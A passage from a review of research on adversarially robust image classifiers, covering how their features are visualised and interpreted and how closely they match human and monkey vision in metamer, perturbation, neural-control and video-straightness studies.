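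A known Lipschitz bound helps if it is small enough. If the activation can change by at most 0.1 per unit of L2 distance, it can fall by at most 0.5 within a distance of 5 of the best image. But changing every colour value by 0.05 already moves a 224×224 image a distance of 19, so the guarantee covers only near-copies of the synthetic image. Adversarial training gives no such known bound, though it makes networks less sensitive in practice.

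There is weak evidence that smoother units are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues used the human results for 84 GoogLeNet units and found that people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36 between the angle of this change and human accuracy). They call the evidence preliminary because a broader measure of how straight the search path was showed no relation to human accuracy.

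Another approach is to look for the range of images that strongly activate a unit, rather than a single best image. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a unit's preferred image, measured at a chosen layer, while keeping the unit's response close to the original. They applied this to the class-score units of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Maximising differences in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising differences in middle layers changed texture and in deep layers changed pose.

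In a recognition test with 25 people and 12 answer choices, the robust network's images were easier to identify overall. But when the search varied the deep layers, they became harder to identify while the standard network's became easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank. These results call for caution because the search builds its images with a generator trained on natural-looking pictures, which adds some realism. The responses were also only roughly constant, falling by 34% on average in the pixel-level tests on the robust network. Still, even when a unit's preferred image was clear, people did not always recognise the other images that produced a similar response.

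### Using a robust network to explain another one

Because robust features are easy to visualize, some researchers use them to study networks that are not robust. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, looked for visual attributes that go with a classifier's mistakes. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the photographs of one class through a robust ResNet-50 and record its 2,048 final activations.
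2. Run the same photographs through the classifier under study and note which ones it gets wrong.
3. Choose the 20 robust features that carry the most information about those errors, and train a shallow decision tree to predict the errors from them.
4. Show an engineer what the tree's features respond to, using the most activating photographs, heatmaps and gradient ascent.

For a standard ResNet-50, the tree for purses split on a feature that seemed to detect buckles. The network misclassified 41.8% of purse photographs with a low value of this feature and about 21% of the others (calculated from the published figures). For photographs the network labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, the relevant feature seemed to detect collars. The label was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when that feature was low.

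The method doesn't show that the standard network relies on buckles and collars. The buckle feature, for example, belongs to the robust network. Photographs without a buckle may mostly show soft cloth bags, and the standard network may fail on them because it relies on the texture of leather. The tree would look the same in that case. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that when the network under study is not robust, the features may be attributes of the data and not part of that network. To test the buckle explanation, a researcher could edit buckles out of purse photographs and check whether the standard network's answers change.

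The method's scores also suggest that it works better on robust networks. With a single split per tree, Singla and colleagues found a substantial group of errors for 98% of classes in a robust network and 60% in a standard one. With three levels of splits, both figures were 90% when photographs were grouped by true label, but the robust network still scored higher when they were grouped by prediction (80% against 65%). The remaining gap may exist because some of the standard network's errors depend on signals that the robust network has learned to ignore, so the robust network's features cannot describe them.

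Crowd workers rated more than 800 of 1,200 features as fairly easy to describe. When asked which view helped most, they chose heatmaps on photographs in 43% of answers, synthetic images made by gradient ascent in 18%, and both in 32%. In a second study, all 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe the features for at least one of the two groups of photographs they inspected, but that study examined a robust network, which matched the network used as the lens.

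*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses a robust network to decide which changes to an image count as small. The method explains a standard VGG-19 classifier by finding a similar image that the classifier labels differently. It starts with a path of generated images, for example from a cat to an arbitrary dog, and smooths the path so that a robust ResNet-50's activations change as little as possible along it. It then moves the dog end of the path towards the cat, while a classification loss keeps the label "dog".

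On animal faces, the resulting images changed the label 95% of the time, about as often as those of four earlier methods (92% to 98%). They were much closer to the originals than the best rival's images when distance was measured with a second robust network (0.31 against 1.75), which is the kind of measure the method was designed to minimise. The lead was small with a standard network (0.53 against 0.65), and one rival's images were closer in plain L2 distance.

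These images are valid counterfactuals because the classifier labels them "dog", but they are weaker evidence of why it does so. If the VGG-19 relies on a faint pixel pattern, adding that pattern is the smallest change that flips its answer. The robust distance is meant to exclude such changes, so the search has to make a visible one, such as lengthening the snout. The classifier might be responding to the snout, or to a faint pattern that the generator produced along with it. Repeating the search with a standard network's distance, or blurring the finished image and classifying it again, would help to distinguish these cases.

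### Circuits can change while unit scores stay the same

Most of these tools try to explain single units, but training can change how units work together without making any of them easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. They placed each layer's units on a grid and penalised differences between neighbouring units' weights, to bring units with similar roles together as in the brain's visual areas.

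One experiment tested which units the network uses by taking the 16 units that a class activated most, copying their activations from an image of that class into the processing of another image, and measuring how much the class score changed. This change was divided by the effect of copying 16 random units. The unit score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how selectively a unit responds to particular classes.

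| Penalty weight | Effect relative to random units | Mean unit selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The influence of a class's top units rose by two thirds, while unit selectivity barely changed. The evidence that spatial clustering caused this is weaker. The 16 top units were on average only 6% closer together on the grid than in the ordinary network. The statistical evidence is strong if each of the 60 combinations of class and training run counts as a separate observation (p < 0.0001), but weak if only the three training runs do (p = 0.082). Ranka and colleagues note that the selectivity score could miss units that respond to textures or object parts shared by several classes.

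This was not adversarial training, but the same gap could affect comparisons of standard and robust networks. Even if a robust network's units score no better than a standard network's, as in most of the human results with photographs, the two networks could combine their units very differently. Copying activations between images would test for this directly, because it measures what changes the class score.

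## How closely robust networks match human vision

People recognise more in images synthesised from robust networks than in those from standard ones, which suggests that robust networks respond to images more as humans do. Researchers have tested this by showing such images to people, and to monkeys while recording from their neurons. Robust networks usually match biological vision more closely than standard ones when the images come from the networks themselves. This advantage mostly disappears in tests that compare how networks and brains sort many different images.

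### Images a network treats as identical

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for changes that a network ignores but people notice, the reverse of an adversarial example. Starting from random noise, they used inversion to generate images, called model metamers, whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a photograph. If a network ignores only what people also ignore, a metamer of a cat photograph should still look like a cat to people.

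People recognised metamers from the early layers of ten standard networks but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, although the networks still gave them the same label as the original image. Neither training without labels nor training on Stylized-ImageNet solved the problem.

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all five robust networks first tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Constraining the metamers to be smoother also made them easier to recognise for a standard AlexNet, but less so than adversarial training did. Even so, people found late-layer metamers from the robust networks harder to recognise than photographs.

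A network's degree of robustness explained little about how well people recognised its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other had a fixed first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised the filtering network's metamers much more easily.

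Other networks also recognised a standard network's late-layer metamers poorly and did better with those of robust networks. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some quirks peculiar to one network. They also point out that passing the test proves little by itself, since a network that copied its input would pass.

### Changing what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used ResNet-50s to perturb photographs and then asked people what they saw. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 30, and random perturbations of that size do not disrupt human recognition. A perturbation of length 30 spread evenly over an image changes each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. The L2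 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

Perturbations of length 30 from a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 led people to report a different category about 90% of the time, while those from a standard network had almost no effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with one from the target category, within the same length limit, did not work.

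These human responses confirm what researchers had judged by eye in earlier studies of perceptually aligned gradients. They are weaker evidence that human vision has the flaws that adversarial examples expose in networks, because if the perturbation has added cat-like features to a dog, a person who answers "cat" is reporting what is now in the picture.

The match was also incomplete, since people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second network trained the same way did. A training budget of 1 gave much weaker effects on people than a budget of 3, and a budget of 10 gave no further improvement. Networks trained with an L-infinity budget were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained with an L2 budget.

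### Steering neurons in monkeys

The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the brain pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded from about ten sites at a time in the IT cortex of macaques viewing at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and used it to design image perturbations meant to raise activity at chosen sites. The next day, the perturbed images shifted activity in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, although the perturbations were nearly invisible.

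At one site, unperturbed images produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and perturbed images averaged 514. The network generally predicted larger effects than were measured. The researchers did not test a standard network, so the experiment does not show that robustness was responsible.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of IT sites in two macaques. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to generate series of altered photographs meant to raise or lower a site's activity in even steps. The correlation between intended and measured activity was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. These averages cover only five sites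 per monkey, but the gap is large in both animals. An abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* also reports successful control with an adversarially trained vision transformer.

### Why equal predictions can hide a difference

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two networks can predict a neuron equally well but differ in how well they can be used to control it. Natural images vary much more in their coarse patterns than in their fine ones, so a model can give fine patterns far too much weight and still predict the neuron's responses to natural images almost as well.

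Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, with weight 1, and a model of it gives that pattern weight 1 and an irrelevant fine pattern weight 3. Across photographs, the coarse pattern varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the fine one with 0.05, so the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the neuron's responses. But an image change of length 1 in the direction that raises the prediction most increases it by 3.16 and the neuron's response by only 0.32, because most of the change goes into the fine pattern. Robust networks respond weakly to such patterns, so a model built on one is less prone to this error.

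*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025) reports signs of the same problem in models of the human brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ResNet-50s to existing brain scans of four people, covering regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. All the networks predicted the scans about equally well. But perturbations too small to see caused large changes in the standard networks' predictions, and a perturbation that changed one network's prediction had little effect on another's.

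Perturbations from robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. When the researchers allowed larger perturbations, those from robust networks altered the predicted response of the face region by making an image more or less face-like, while those from standard networks produced the same predicted change with invisible noise. The robust networks' perturbations therefore fit what neuroscientists already know about the regions studied.

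The evidence still doesn't fully support the word "brain-like" in the title. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone viewing the altered images, and they say new experiments must test the predictions. Some of the transfer between the robust networks may also have occurred because they shared one architecture and differed only in their adversarial training.

### Robust networks agree with each other, not with monkeys

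Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured how closely observers agree on which images in one category look most like another, such as which boats look most like cars. Two observers can disagree on this even if both classify every image correctly. The observers were networks and two macaques, with 100 recorded neurons per monkey, and the test had 3,200 images in eight categories. For each pair of categories, the researchers found the direction in an observer's activity that best separates the two and recorded each image's position along it. They then correlated these positions between observers, correcting for noise.

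| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks of different designs more similar to each other but no more similar to the monkeys. Agreement among robust networks is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the features biological vision uses. Qian and colleagues note that 100 neurons from each of two monkeys is a small sample, so the exact values could change with more recordings. But the robust networks' agreement with the monkeys would have to rise a great deal to match the monkeys' agreement with each other.

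### Images that split robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues searched an image generator and found 1,008 images that each lead two robust classifiers to favour different classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every image had ten human answers.

| Comparison | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust classifiers with people | Those made to split the classifier from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
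| Majority of the other participants with each person | The same | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The same four classifiers with people | Those made from pairs of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 uninvolved robust classifiers with people | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One participant with another | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The figures in the first row had to average 50%, so their average is not evidence that the classifiers failed to match people. If two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, any person's answer matches exactly one of them, so the pair's average agreement is 50% however humanlike the classifiers are. Each of the four classifiers appeared in three of the six pairs, so the average over all four must also be 50%, and the reported figures do average 50.0%.

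No classifier in that row did better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues showed in a simulation that if people's choices had followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier could have reached about 86% on its own images. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. Instead, people's answers split between 42% and 58% for every pair, with no significant preference for either classifier.

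Reznik and colleagues also found close to 50% agreement on images that all ten people classified alike, and on answers that people said they were certain about. The same arithmetic applies to those subsets, so these results add less than they seem to.

The search also selected images on which classifiers disagree. Any two classifiers that are not identical must disagree on some images, and on each of these at least one of them contradicts the human majority. The test can show that such images exist and that people mostly agree about them, but not how often a robust classifier would contradict people on ordinary photographs.

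The arithmetic does not limit the 17 uninvolved classifiers, so their 14-point gap to human agreement is better evidence of a mismatch. Image selection may still have widened the gap. The 17 came from RobustBench and were trained to resist similar attacks, so images that confuse two robust classifiers may also confuse the others. Human answers played no part in the selection. Among these 17, more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often.

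Reznik and colleagues' experiment shows that robust classifiers fall short of human agreement. They did not test standard networks, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial training moved the classifiers closer to people or further away.

### Whether local similarity explains the conflict

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. Reznik and colleagues suggest that robust networks could therefore resemble human vision near photographs and differ from it elsewhere, as their generated images seem to show. Prince and colleagues' monkey experiment supports this distinction between local and global similarity, because two networks predicted responses across varied photographs equally well, but one predicted the effects of targeted changes much better than the other.

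But not all the evidence fits a division between near and far, because the benefits of adversarial training reach well beyond the region it directly constrains. Metamers start from noise and can end up far from the photograph they match, yet adversarial training makes them easier to recognise. The perturbations that changed people's answers were up to ten times the size allowed in training. They worked even when the starting image was random noise, although the results often did not look convincing.

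The experiments also test different things. A network can change what a person sees using a single direction in pixel space that affects them both, but to agree with people on every image, it has to weigh all its features as they do. Suppose a network and a person both use a mane as evidence for "lion", but the network gives wheels much more weight. Adding a mane to a dog could make both answer "lion", while an animal with something like wheels could make only the network answer "race car". A network that shares only some features with people can therefore change what they see and still disagree with them on other images.

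The favourable studies mostly compare robust networks with standard ones, while Reznik and colleagues compare them with people. Robust networks can be closer to human vision than standard networks and still be far from it. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on small images that compared a robust network with a standard one. When the two networks disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

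Differences in training may also explain some of the conflict. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers with L-infinity training, which gave weaker control over human answers than L2 training in the 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues. Running both kinds of test on the same networks would show how much this matters.

### Straighter paths through video

Videos can be used to compare networks with human vision without perturbations or category labels. A layer maps each frame to a point in its activation space, so a video traces a path. The path's curvature is the average angle between successive steps. Earlier experiments found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in raw pixels.

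Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured the curvature of the paths that video frames trace through many networks' representations. Standard image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Adversarial training reduced the curvature in every classifier they compared, usually to below that of the pixels. A robust ResNet-50 also gave steadier probabilities for the correct label from frame to frame.

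Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not straighten the videos in this way. A network with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex did not either, although it resists attacks better than a standard network. This agrees with the metamer results, where adversarial training mattered more than robustness itself. Adversarially trained networks that mark which object each pixel belongs to also did not straighten the videos, perhaps because their output has to change whenever something moves.

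The paths may be straighter because the networks are less sensitive to fine detail. Suppose a striped pattern moves four pixels per frame. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels, each frame shifts the pattern by a quarter of a cycle and the path turns by 90 degrees. If they repeat every 128 pixels, the path turns by only about 11 degrees. A network that ignores fine stripes would therefore produce a straighter path even if it had nothing else in common with human vision. Harrington and colleagues did not separate this effect from others, and they compared the networks with published findings about human perception instead of testing people on the same videos.
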